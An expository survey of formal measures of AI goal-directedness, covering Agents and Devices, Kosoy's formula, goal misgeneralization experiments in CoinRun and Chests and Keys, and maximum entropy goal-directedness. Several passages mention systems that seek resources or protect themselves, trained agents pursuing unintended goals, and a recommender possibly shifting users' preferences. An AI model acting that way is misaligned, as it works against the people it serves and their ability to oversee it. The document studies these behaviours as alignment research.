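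After a private conversation, Shimi said he agreed with Wentworth. He compared the arguments for a definition to a set of equations, and the definition to a solution. If the equations have many solutions, it is misleading to call one of them *the* solution. He began looking for arguments that would leave only one formula. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021), he used his own statistics as an example of rushing from a vague idea to an ad hoc formula and then studying the formula instead of the idea.

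Shimi's original defense was partly right. The four numbers separate things that the 2020 version had combined in a single distance, such as how often a system succeeds and how directly it gets there. They also let readers find specific mistakes, as Wentworth did with the constant, which is hard to do with a phrase like "well described as pursuing a goal". But they don't give the looser idea a crisp test. Two people who chose different environments, values of n and limits on the mechanical program could get different numbers for the same system, and Shimi gave them no way to decide who was right.

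Wentworth's standard is demanding, and a formula doesn't have to be the only possible one to be useful. If one room is warmer than another in Celsius, it is also warmer in Fahrenheit. But calling a room at 20°C twice as hot as one at 10°C depends on the choice of scale, because the same rooms are at 68°F and 50°F. A measure of goal-directedness could reasonably leave some choices open, as long as its results didn't depend on them. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues later proved that their own measure has several properties they considered desirable, which limits the choices but doesn't rule out other formulas with the same properties.

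Wentworth advised formalizing the concept for one application at a time, then trying to unify the results. A commenter on *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* added that this usually takes at least three applications. Shimi had argued against starting from applications in his dispute with Kokotajlo, but now admitted that he had been wrong. In August 2021 he listed what several applications would require of a definition. It should give a high score to every system that tends to seek resources or protect itself as a means to other ends, and it should include mesa-optimizers and competent but imperfect programs like AlphaGo. A system that tries to do what its overseer would approve of should score lower than one that maximizes a fixed objective. Shimi shared this last intuition but had not yet found a convincing way to explain it.

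## Comparing goal explanations with mechanical ones

When the dispute over mesa-optimizers began in 2019, one formal test for goals already existed. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg asked whether a goal or a mechanical rule better explains what a system does, and gave the answer as a probability. Their paper appeared in May 2018, seven months before Shah admitted to relying on fuzzy intuitions, so it was not a reply to the forum critics. They wanted to formalize Dennett's stances, and their work grew out of discussions at a 2016 workshop on conceptions of agency. Their test closely resembles Fernandez's informal suggestion that a goal should be the *best* way to predict a system.

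### Agents and devices

In this scheme, a *device* is a rule that gives the probabilities of the system's next action, based on everything the system has observed and done so far. An *agent* has a utility function instead. It takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, the error rate. An observer can predict a device by applying its rule, but has to predict an agent by working out which actions would serve its goal.

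Orseau and colleagues illustrated the difference with three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a network from AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. On this view, a system can have a goal without any internal search.

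The calculation has four steps:

1. List the possible devices and give each a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Work out how probable each device makes the observed actions, and take the weighted average. Call this D.
3. Do the same for the possible goals, averaging over error rates as well. Call this A.
4. Divide: the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D).

The last step assumes that agents and devices start out equally likely and that there is no third possibility.

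The weights favor simplicity. In the general version of the theory, a device that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Weighting goals in the same way deals with the triviality problem. Suppose a system takes 100 steps on a grid, each in one of four directions. A utility function that rewards exactly that path fits perfectly, but it takes about 200 bits to write down, so its weight is about 2^−200. A device that picks directions at random gives the path a probability of 4^−100, which equals 2^−200. The contrived goal therefore explains the path no better than chance does.

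Another problem is that if any program can be a device, one of them can contain a planner and a goal and behave just like an agent. The goal explanation's only advantage over this device is then the length of the planner, however much behavior the observer sees. Orseau and colleagues suggested also penalizing devices for computing time. But agents in their scheme face no such penalty for planning, so now everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they proposed lowering the weight of a goal from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ, which reduces the weight of a 20-bit goal by a further factor of about a million. A critic on the Alignment Forum called this ad hoc, which seems fair, since nothing in the argument favors doubling the exponent over, say, multiplying it by 1.5.

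### Balloons in a maze

The experiments avoided these difficulties by using short lists. A triangle moved around a grid that contained walls and four colored balloons, and the experimenters chose its path. The four possible goals, one for each balloon, had equal weights. The devices could see only the cell directly in front (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and remember only their last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, rules that always give the same move in the same situation. The experiments also allowed for devices that sometimes depart from their rule.

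Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that one kind of explanation assigns to the path. Lower scores are better, and each additional point divides the probability by about 2.7.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
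| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

In another run the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The calculation favored describing it as a device, though Orseau and colleagues noted that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls. So this is a full operational test, and it can classify a system as having no goal. The long route to the blue balloon also shows that an agent can be quite inefficient and still pass, because a mechanical rule does not easily produce such a route.

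The result for the random path is less satisfactory. Both explanations score worse than choosing each of the four moves with probability 1/4, which would give 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6. The formula still has to divide the probability between them, and it gives the device 92%, so a careful user would also look at the raw scores.

The path with a change of direction matters most for the charge. Orseau and colleagues scored it twice. If an agent must keep one goal for the whole run, the agent score is 92.14 and the odds favor the device by about a trillion to 1. If an agent may occasionally change its goal, the score is 30.30 and the odds favor the agent by about 700 trillion to 1. They had a good reason to allow changes, because earlier researchers studying how people interpret actions had noted that people often switch goals partway. But the path is the same in both calculations, and the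 result reverses because of a decision about what counts as an agent.

### How the list of rivals decides the verdict

An illustration with invented numbers shows the same thing for the mechanical side. A walker on an open grid takes six steps in a straight line. One explanation is that it is heading for one of ten equally likely places, and takes the right step each time with probability 0.9. Only one of the ten lies straight ahead, and the other nine predict the path so badly that we can ignore them. This explanation gives the path a probability of

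1/10 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.053.

The only rival is a random walker, which gives it (1/4)⁶ ≈ 0.00024. The goal wins by about 218 to 1.

Now add another kind of explanation, with the same starting odds as the other two. It consists of four rules of the form "keep moving this way", one for each direction, and each rule is also followed with probability 0.9. The rule for the right direction gives the path a probability of

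1/4 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.133.

The rule is favored over the goal by 2.5 to 1, although the walker hasn't done anything new, because there are only four directions to choose from, compared with ten places.

An obstacle on the path would help distinguish the two explanations. If a wall blocks the seventh step and the shortest way round begins with a step to the left, the goal-seeker takes that step with probability 0.9. Under the rule, the walker most likely pushes against the wall, and steps left with a probability of only 0.1/3, or about 0.033. A step to the left would therefore shift the odds by a factor of 27, to about 11 to 1 in favor of the goal explanation.

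But someone can then propose better rules. Suppose each of the four rules comes in three versions, one that pushes at obstacles, one that turns left and one that turns right. That makes twelve rules with a weight of 1/12 each. "Keep going, and turn left at obstacles" now predicts all seven steps as well as the goal does, and the goal's lead shrinks to about 1.2 to 1. Each rule gets a smaller share of the weight as more are added, which stops a tester from explaining everything with an enormous list. Still, a tester who never thought of the left-turning rule would report a clear goal.

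Something similar could happen in the balloon maze. The list of devices there includes only those that see one cell ahead, so it leaves out "walk towards any magenta balloon in sight". Barnett's nearest-key network, which follows a similar rule, could take a straight path to its target and be classed as an agent by a wide margin. It might not be if the list included devices that can see down a corridor. A later measure, the maximum entropy goal-directedness of MacDermott and colleagues, uses no list of devices and compares the goal with a uniform guess, as in the first round of the illustration.

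*Agents and Devices* calls its definition of agency "relative" in its subtitle and acknowledges that the probability depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. This dependence is a limited problem, because two people who agree on the lists and weights will get the same number. The phrase "well described as pursuing a goal" does not guarantee such agreement. If two people disagree on the lists or weights, they can find the item on which they differ, but they have no rule for settling the difference.

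The forum critic also objected that a trivial goal, such as a reward that is the same everywhere, makes every policy optimal and would therefore predict any behavior as well as possible. This seems to be a mistake. When several actions are equally good, the formula divides the probability among them, so a constant reward gives each of the four moves a probability of at most 1/4 and does no better than a random walker.

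The sounder objection is that agents in this scheme know what is best and sometimes err at random, whereas real mistakes have a pattern. An average chess player's beliefs lead them to make moves that no optimal player would consider. The bounded planners of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model such mistakes much better, though their method includes no devices to compare agents with.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

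Vanessa Kosoy's formula, which the 2021 literature review recommended but found hard to judge, compares lengths of programs instead of probabilities. She worked it out after corresponding with Shimi. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g, where g is a positive number, if there is some utility function U and some set of beliefs ζ such that, for every policy π′:

if E(π′) ≥ E(π), then K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

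The terms are as follows:

- ζ (a *prior*) gives the probability of each observation after each possible history, and so represents what the agent believes about its environment.
- E(π) is the utility one should expect from following π if those beliefs are right.
- K is description complexity, in bits.
- ζ₀ is the *Solomonoff prior*, a standard starting point that considers every computable environment and favors the simple ones.
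- D(ζ₀‖ζ) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures in bits how far the agent's beliefs depart from the starting point.

If π scores g for a goal, any policy that does at least as well as π must take at least g more bits to describe than the goal and the beliefs together. For example, if the goal takes 200 bits, the beliefs take 300, and the shortest program that does at least as well as π takes 10,000, then π scores 9,500 for that goal. Describing what the system wants and believes then takes far fewer bits than describing what it does.

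The formula penalizes complexity in beliefs as well as goals because either can be contrived. An agent that twitches is perfectly rational if it believes that any other movement leads to disaster. When a commenter asked about rewards for following one's own policy, like the one in Shah's argument, Kosoy replied that such a reward takes about as long to describe as the policy, so g is roughly zero. A positive score requires a goal with a much shorter description than the policy. A huge table of random moves also fails to score above zero, though it takes many bits to describe. It does badly at any simple goal, so a short program can do just as well, and the goal of reproducing the table takes as long to describe as the table.

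Kosoy at first thought that length alone could not work. "The best policy for U, given ζ" describes a policy and is hardly longer than U and ζ, so perfect agents would have no surplus. Her original version therefore also counted computing time and memory, both when the policy runs and when a program prepares it. She then noticed that the problem disappears in the unlimited version. The Solomonoff prior consists of computable environments, but no program can compute the prior itself, so that description isn't a program that can be run. She called a policy perfectly goal-directed if no computable policy can match it, which makes g infinite.

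### Why a higher score means better performance

Kosoy gave the 2021 review a short proof that the score tracks success. The proof compares two policies, π₁ and π₂, that have the same goal and beliefs but different scores, g₁ > g₂. The combined complexity of the goal and beliefs is c.

1. Since π₁ scores g₁, every policy that does at least as well as π₁ takes at least c + g₁ bits.
2. Since π₂ scores less than g₁, the same is not true of π₂. Some policy π does at least as well as π₂ and takes fewer than c + g₁ bits.
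3. By step 1, a policy that short can't do as well as π₁. So π does worse than π₁.
4. Since π₂ does no better than π, it also does worse than π₁.

If c is 500 bits, scores of 9,500 for π₁ and 4,000 for π₂ mean that some program shorter than 10,000 bits can match π₂, but none can match π₁.

The converse nearly holds. If π₁ does better than π₂, every policy that does at least as well as π₁ also does at least as well as π₂, so the score of π₁ is at least as high. So for a fixed goal and beliefs, the score ranks policies by how well they do, apart from ties. This satisfies the review's test about efficiency, but it also means a weak Go player who is trying hard scores no higher than a strong one, and may score much lower. Shimi had wanted a measure that separated effort from ability.

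### What stands in the way of using it

Nobody can compute the score. Finding K requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those may run forever, and there is no general method for determining which ones will stop. The formula also requires the Solomonoff prior, which is uncomputable for similar reasons, and a search through every possible goal, set of beliefs and rival policy. The version with limits on time and memory avoids some of this, but Kosoy listed the difficulty of evaluating it as an open problem.

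Another drawback of the unlimited version is that K ignores running time. A program that plays Go by examining every continuation to the end of the game is short, though it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. K still counts it as an alternative to any Go player, which limits how high AlphaGo can score for the goal of winning. The limited version fixes this by adding the logarithm of the running time, so searching all strings of n bits adds about as much to the total as writing out n bits. A reader commenting on *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* raised a similar concern about ADAM, a later measure of agency in Kosoy's research program. The reader thought some very agentic programs might get low scores because explicit optimization algorithms are simple.

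The arbitrary choice of programming language matters less for this formula than for its rivals. Changing the language shifts g by at most a constant, as it does for K, and doesn't affect which policies are perfectly goal-directed. Kosoy contrasted this with an older measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. For some choices of language, the agent with the highest score on that measure takes the same action forever, because any other action might leave it with permanently low reward.

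The 2021 review found that a finite score reveals less about an agent's behavior than an infinite one. An infinite score means that the policy is optimal, so an observer can predict that it will do as well as possible. A finite score only sets a minimum length for the policy. If an agent that fetches coffee also hums a different random tune on every trip, and its goal doesn't concern tunes, a full description of its behavior may be a million bits longer with no change in its score. Knowing the goal would then leave most of its behavior unexplained. In response to the charge, the formula shows that the looser idea can have an exact, nontrivial meaning, but it doesn't give a procedure that anyone could carry out.

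### A definition of goal misgeneralization

*Agents and Devices* did find a use in research on trained networks. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that keep their abilities in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. This is close to the middle of the three levels of worry that Shah had distinguished, and they stressed that it can happen without mesa-optimization. Their formal definition cites the 2018 paper and takes over its comparison. A policy undergoes *goal misgeneralization* if two things are true in the new environment:

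- it earns little of the reward it was trained on;
- on average, the agent explanation makes its behavior more probable than the device explanation does.

David Krueger, who joined the project after the first preprint, proposed the definition, and Orseau, whose work it draws on directly, ran the experiment that checked it. Langosco and colleagues also considered predicting how an agent with a given goal would behave by training a learner on that goal and observing it, but judged this intractable. The idea resembles Shimi's 2020 measure of focus, which they don't cite.

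For the check, they wrote paths on a 20-by-20 grid to imitate four situations:

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal where it was in training | 20.8 | 5.7 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 30 | 14.1 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders unless it happens on a memorized route | 69 | 72 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 30.5 | 10.5 | 0.9999 |

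The test classified all four as intended. It distinguished the agent that goes to the wrong place from the one that has lost its way, which a low reward alone can't do. But the paths came from a script, not from trained networks, and the devices could again see only the cell in front of them. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that sensible weights for goals are generally hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in large environments.

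### CoinRun

Their main experiments therefore relied on judgment. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

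Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a different remedy, a method called ACE. An agent using ACE kept learning in the altered levels without any reward information and came to pursue the coin.

"Reach the wall" and "move right" fit the original agent's behavior equally well, so Langosco and colleagues made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent passed through it all 114 times it reached it, which is good evidence that reaching the wall was not its goal. The experiment uses the method from the obstacle illustration, which is to find a situation in which the two explanations predict different behavior.

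The training method also produces a second component, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. An observer would infer the goal "wall" from the critic but "right" from watching the agent move.

The experiment doesn't show whether "move right" is a goal or a rule such as "keep moving this way" combined with some skill at jumping, because a system following that rule would also go straight through the wall. The formal definition is meant to distinguish the two, but Langosco and colleagues applied it only to the grid. For CoinRun, they said that showing a plausible substitute goal exists was enough for their purposes. A rule that covers every enemy and pit might be so long that the goal is the better explanation, but nobody can tell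 without first deciding which rules to allow.

They also built Barnett's Chests and Keys environment to test his thought experiment on a real network. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and afterwards the ratio was reversed. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen. An agent that wanted keys and understood the game would know it already had those. The behavior looks more like a rule of moving towards pictures of keys, though one could also call it a goal combined with a false belief.

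### A definition without a mechanical rival

Shah returned to the subject with colleagues at DeepMind. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, wanted a definition that would cover any learning system, not just reinforcement learning. They based it on two notions:

- A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would make it do the task well there.
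- Its behavior is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the task well there, with no tuning.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting can do what its makers intended, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Shah and colleagues called their definition of capability provisional.

Their main example is an agent in a three-dimensional world that must visit colored spheres in a certain order. In training, a partner that knows the order often leads the way, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It kept following past obstacles and despite repeated penalties that it could observe, and it did far worse than an agent that moves at random.

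They also repeated the CoinRun experiment with ten training runs. The agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it mostly hit the coin by accident. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. Shah and colleagues described the original agent's goal as reaching the end of the level, while Langosco and colleagues had described it as moving right.

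This definition adds a useful requirement of capability to the earlier one, which excludes an agent that could not have reached the coin in the new levels. It is also much easier to apply, since it needs no weights or list of devices. But it drops the comparison with a mechanical explanation, which protected against goals that fit too easily. Shah and colleagues accepted that several goals may be consistent with the same behavior. When choosing examples, they required a "non-trivial task" on which the model does nearly as well as possible, but they didn't define "non-trivial".

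When researchers turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, and they classed this as a failure of ability, not a wrong goal. But the agent was doing very well at staying near the top of the map. Most people would agree that this isn't its goal, but the definition excludes it only if staying there is a trivial task or if a little tuning would not have restored the agent's skill.

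In another example, Shah and colleagues gave a language model, Gopher, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknowns whose values the model had to ask for. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model tended to ask "What's 6?" before answering. They described its goal as asking the user at least one question before giving an answer. The mechanical rule "begin with a question" is just as short and predicts the same behavior, so the 2018 comparison would give no clear reason to prefer the goal explanation.

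## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

At the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt presented a measure that does not require a list of competing mechanical explanations. Like Orseau and colleagues, they started from Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to something to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. Their score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is how much better the best goal-based prediction is than a uniform guess, which gives every available option the same probability.

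### A decision in a causal model

The running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and moves towards it or away from it. The three variables are where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese. A *causal Bayesian network* connects such variables with arrows from causes to effects, and gives the probability of each variable's values for every setting of its direct causes.

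A network like this could also describe a falling stone. To test for a goal, an observer picks one variable as a possible *decision*, here the mouse's move, and adds a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The mouse's policy is the probability of each move given where the cheese is. The utility function is a hypothesis about the mouse, and the test doesn't require finding it inside the animal.

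### Noisily rational policies

A goal alone doesn't predict much, because one mouse that wants cheese may always reach it and another may often blunder. MacDermott and colleagues therefore used a family of policies for each goal, one for each average utility that some policy can achieve. They chose the most random policy that achieves that utility, the one with the highest *entropy*, so that they assumed nothing about the mouse except how well it does.

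When there is only one decision, every policy in the family has the same form:

P(d) = exp(β · U(d)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′))

Here U(d) is the expected utility of option d, and the sum runs over all the options. The number β measures rationality. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. As β grows, probability shifts toward the better options, and at infinite β the policy always picks the best. For positive, finite β, the more expected utility a mistake loses, the less often the policy makes it. If the mouse's utilities are +1 and −1 and β is the natural logarithm of 2, the better move has probability 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8.

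### The score for a two-option choice

For a policy π and a utility function U, the definition is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π\*(D | observations) − log (1/n) ) ].

The maximum is over all policies π\* in the family for U. The sum is over the system's decisions D, and n is the number of options at each decision. E_π is an average over what happens when the system follows its actual policy. Each term compares the probability of the system's choice under the goal-based model with its probability under a uniform guess. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits.

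Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability p. The family contains a policy for every probability q from 0 to 1, and its average logarithm is p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q). This is highest when q = p, so

MEG = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Probability of the better option | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues report these scores in natural logarithms, as 0.19 for the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time and 0.69 for the mouse that always succeeds. The scores can be read as evidence. For the 80% mouse, 0.28 bits per choice adds up to about 7 bits over 25 choices, so the goal-based model typically makes the observed moves more than a hundred times as probable as the guess does.

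In the bottom rows of the table, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high for the goal of getting it as a mouse that always gets it, because the family includes negative values of β, which favor the worse options. MacDermott and colleagues defended this result on the ground that the score measures how unlikely a system's performance on some utility function is to be accidental, and reliable failure isn't accidental either. They also offered a signed version, which is negative when the system does worse than random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) also used negative scores for worse-than-random performance, in a different measure. The signed version seems better for identifying a system's goal, but the sign makes little difference for detecting whether the system has any goal.

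### When nobody knows the goal

Often an observer can't write down the utility function. For example, someone might suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. In such cases, MEG takes a class of utility functions and returns the highest score of any function in the class.

An observer with no particular class of utility functions in mind can instead name some *target variables*, and the class is then all utility functions of those variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three utility functions matter: one that prefers cheese, one that prefers no cheese, and one that is indifferent. The first two always have the same score, and the indifferent one scores 0.

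The choice of targets can hide a goal. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch the cheese half the time and to avoid it the other half, and the robot always obeys. If the only target is the cheese, the robot seems to move at random and scores 0. If the instruction is also a target, the utility function "cheese when told to fetch, none when told to avoid" predicts every move, and the score is 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues therefore regarded a score as the evidence of goal-directedness in a particular set of variables, so a low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong ones.

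### Leaving out the system's own actions

The opposite mistake brings back the triviality problem. If the targets include the system's own actions, and any utility function is allowed, every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoided this by letting the observer leave the actions out and choose targets that the actions affect. They said this problem is why measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little.

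The row of squares shows how much difference this makes. An agent starts on square 10 and plays LRRL. If its moves are targets, a utility function that rewards exactly LRRL predicts them with certainty. A uniform guess gives the sequence a probability of 1/16, so the score is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the maximum for four moves with two options each.

If the only target is the final square, the best-fitting goal is "end on square 10". Six of the sixteen histories end there, and the most random policy that always succeeds gives each of them a probability of 1/6. The score falls to log₂(16/6), or about 1.42 bits. If the agent starts on square 12 half the time and still plays LRRL, the best-fitting goal becomes "end on 10 or 12". Ten of the sixteen histories from either start satisfy that goal, and the score falls to log₂(16/10), or about 0.68 bits.

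Other agents and targets on the same row, with the same two starting squares, give these averages:

| Behavior | Target variables | MEG in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plays LRRL | Its own moves | 4 |
| Plays LRRL | Final square | 0.68 |
| Plays LRRL | Starting and final squares | 1.42 |
| Always ends on square 10 | Final square | 1.71 |
| Always moves right | Final square | 4 |

The agent that seeks square 10 now scores well above the one that plays LRRL regardless. Adding the starting square to the targets makes the sentry's goal of returning to its post count, which raises the score for LRRL. People can still disagree about which goals count, but each answer now comes with a list of variables that others can inspect.

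Leaving out the actions isn't enough if they can be worked out from the targets. The squares visited after square 10 are 9, 10, 11 and 10, which reveal every move, so a utility function that rewards exactly this list would again score 4 bits. MacDermott and colleagues prevented this in their experiments by giving each state its own utility and adding up the utilities along the way, so no utility function could single out an entire path.

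The last row of the table shows a different problem. The agent always moves right, so the goal "further right is better" and the rule "move right" both predict its every move. Orseau and colleagues would compare the two. MEG compares the goal only with a uniform guess, so it gives this agent the highest possible score. It answers the charge that any behavior fits some goal, but it can't show that a goal explains the behavior better than a simple rule.

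### What the measure guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure has several properties they thought any such measure should have. One is that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. In his objection to Shimi's explainability formula, Wentworth had shown that adding a constant could change that formula's score.

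The family of policies comes from Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy method, a form of inverse reinforcement learning whose users often fix β at 1. With β fixed, a mouse that always gets the cheese would score 0.82 bits when the utilities are +1 and −1, but 0.97 bits when they are +2 and −2, although the goal is the same. MEG is calculated using the best value of β, so doubling the utilities halves that value and leaves the score unchanged. In the signed version, multiplying the utilities by a negative number would reverse the sign of the score, as it should, because the goal becomes its opposite.

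The score is never negative, because the family always includes the uniform guess used as the baseline. It is 0 for a system that chooses uniformly at random. The highest possible score is the sum of log n over all the decisions, which a system reaches by following a uniquely optimal or uniquely worst policy. If several policies are optimal, following one of them is weaker evidence and may score less. A larger problem allows a higher score because it offers more chances for evidence, so scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable. A reader pointed out on the forum that the original proof of the lower bound was wrong, and one of the authors replied that the result still held and replaced the proof.

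A system also scores 0 for any utility function that it can't affect. All policies then do equally well, so the most random of them is the uniform guess, and assuming the goal doesn't improve predictions of the system's behavior.

The last result concerns goals that are means to other goals. If a system affects next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score with tomorrow's state as the target is at least as high as its score with next week's. A tester applying the 2021 review's far-sightedness test can therefore find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the outcome. But the tester can't tell from the score for tomorrow's state whether the system wants that state for its own sake or as a step towards something later.

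### Computing it

For a system that makes many decisions in turn, the utility of an option includes everything that may follow from it. An algorithm called soft value iteration works backwards from the last step to find these values for a given β. The rest of the calculation for a known utility function is a loop:

1. Start with some β and work out the noisily rational policy.
2. Subtract that policy's expected utility from the system's own.
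3. If the system does better, raise β. If it does worse, lower β.
4. Repeat until the two match.

For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, the expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the loop settles at the value of β given earlier. Predictive accuracy has only one peak, so the loop can't get stuck at a false one. When the goal is unknown, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network and β together. This search can get stuck at a false peak, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

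Neither algorithm needs a causal diagram, but both must be able to run different policies in the environment, so a recording of past behavior is not enough. MacDermott and colleagues also warned that the calculation may become intractable in large environments.

They tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, where it earns 10 points. The squares between them along the top are a cliff that costs 10 points, every other square costs 1, and with probability 0.3 a wind blows the agent one square further up than it meant to go. In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy except that it acted at random a certain share of the time. The scores are in natural logarithms, so each unit is worth about 1.44 bits:

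| Share of random actions | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

The other experiment used agents with no random actions and made the goal larger, from one square to four:

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
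|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward generally falls as the goal grows, because more policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. When the goal is a single square, the unknown-goal algorithm found a score of 34.3, but the actual reward scores 37.8, which shows why the algorithm's results are lower bounds.

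Across the two tables, an optimal agent scores 37.8 for the actual reward, but one that acts at random 10% of the time scores only 2.4. MacDermott and colleagues did not discuss this drop, which is probably due to the cliff. A noisily rational agent seldom makes a mistake that loses 10 points, while an agent that errs at random may step off the cliff as readily as it takes a harmless detour. The model needs a small β to match the second agent's low score, and it then predicts the other 90% of the moves badly. MEG allows only for mistakes that become rarer as they lose more reward. Orseau and colleagues assumed random errors, so their method would have had no trouble with this agent.

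### Agents that would adapt

MacDermott and colleagues credited *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which MacDermott and Everitt had co-written, as their inspiration. That paper proposed that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximize profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider.

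To turn this into a procedure, they paired every variable with a *mechanism*, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. In their mouse example, the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. An experimenter reverses the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse switches to going left, its decision rule responds to the mechanism for the cheese.

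The experimenter then makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the cheese, it had been adapting for the sake of the consequences, and the algorithm labels its move a decision. A similar test separates ends from means. The mouse also adapts to changes in the ice, but it stops when its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so the algorithm labels the cheese as the utility and the position as a means to it.

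Kenton and colleagues proved that their algorithms recover the correct decisions and utilities under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes, which few real systems do. Their test can also give surprising results. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep turning on the heater in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool. But the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. For the same reason, most policies trained by reinforcement learning are not agents once training has stopped, but the training process is. Barnett's nearest-key network would fail this test, as it failed the psychologists' test for habits, because it can no longer learn.

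The algorithm is an operational test that can return "no agent". MacDermott and colleagues objected that someone first has to label the mechanisms by hand, and that the definition doesn't determine which variables to label. They drew the same mouse example with and without labeled mechanisms, and the algorithm found an agent only in the labeled version. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) gives both versions the same score. It also measures the degree of goal-directedness instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, and it treats utility as the observer's hypothesis rather than as a variable already in the world.

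But MEG does not test how a system would behave if the world were changed. Suppose someone models the rock's size as a decision among eight sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe. The rock then scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the maximum, for the goal of blocking it. Kenton and colleagues had raised the same objection to the method of Orseau and colleagues, which also considers only what a system actually does. MacDermott and colleagues recognized this as the main drawback of their measure and suggested also calculating MEG under experimental changes, but left that for future work. The drawback matters for goal misgeneralization because the goals of reaching red objects and reaching doors predict an agent's path in training equally well.

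### Where the measure came from

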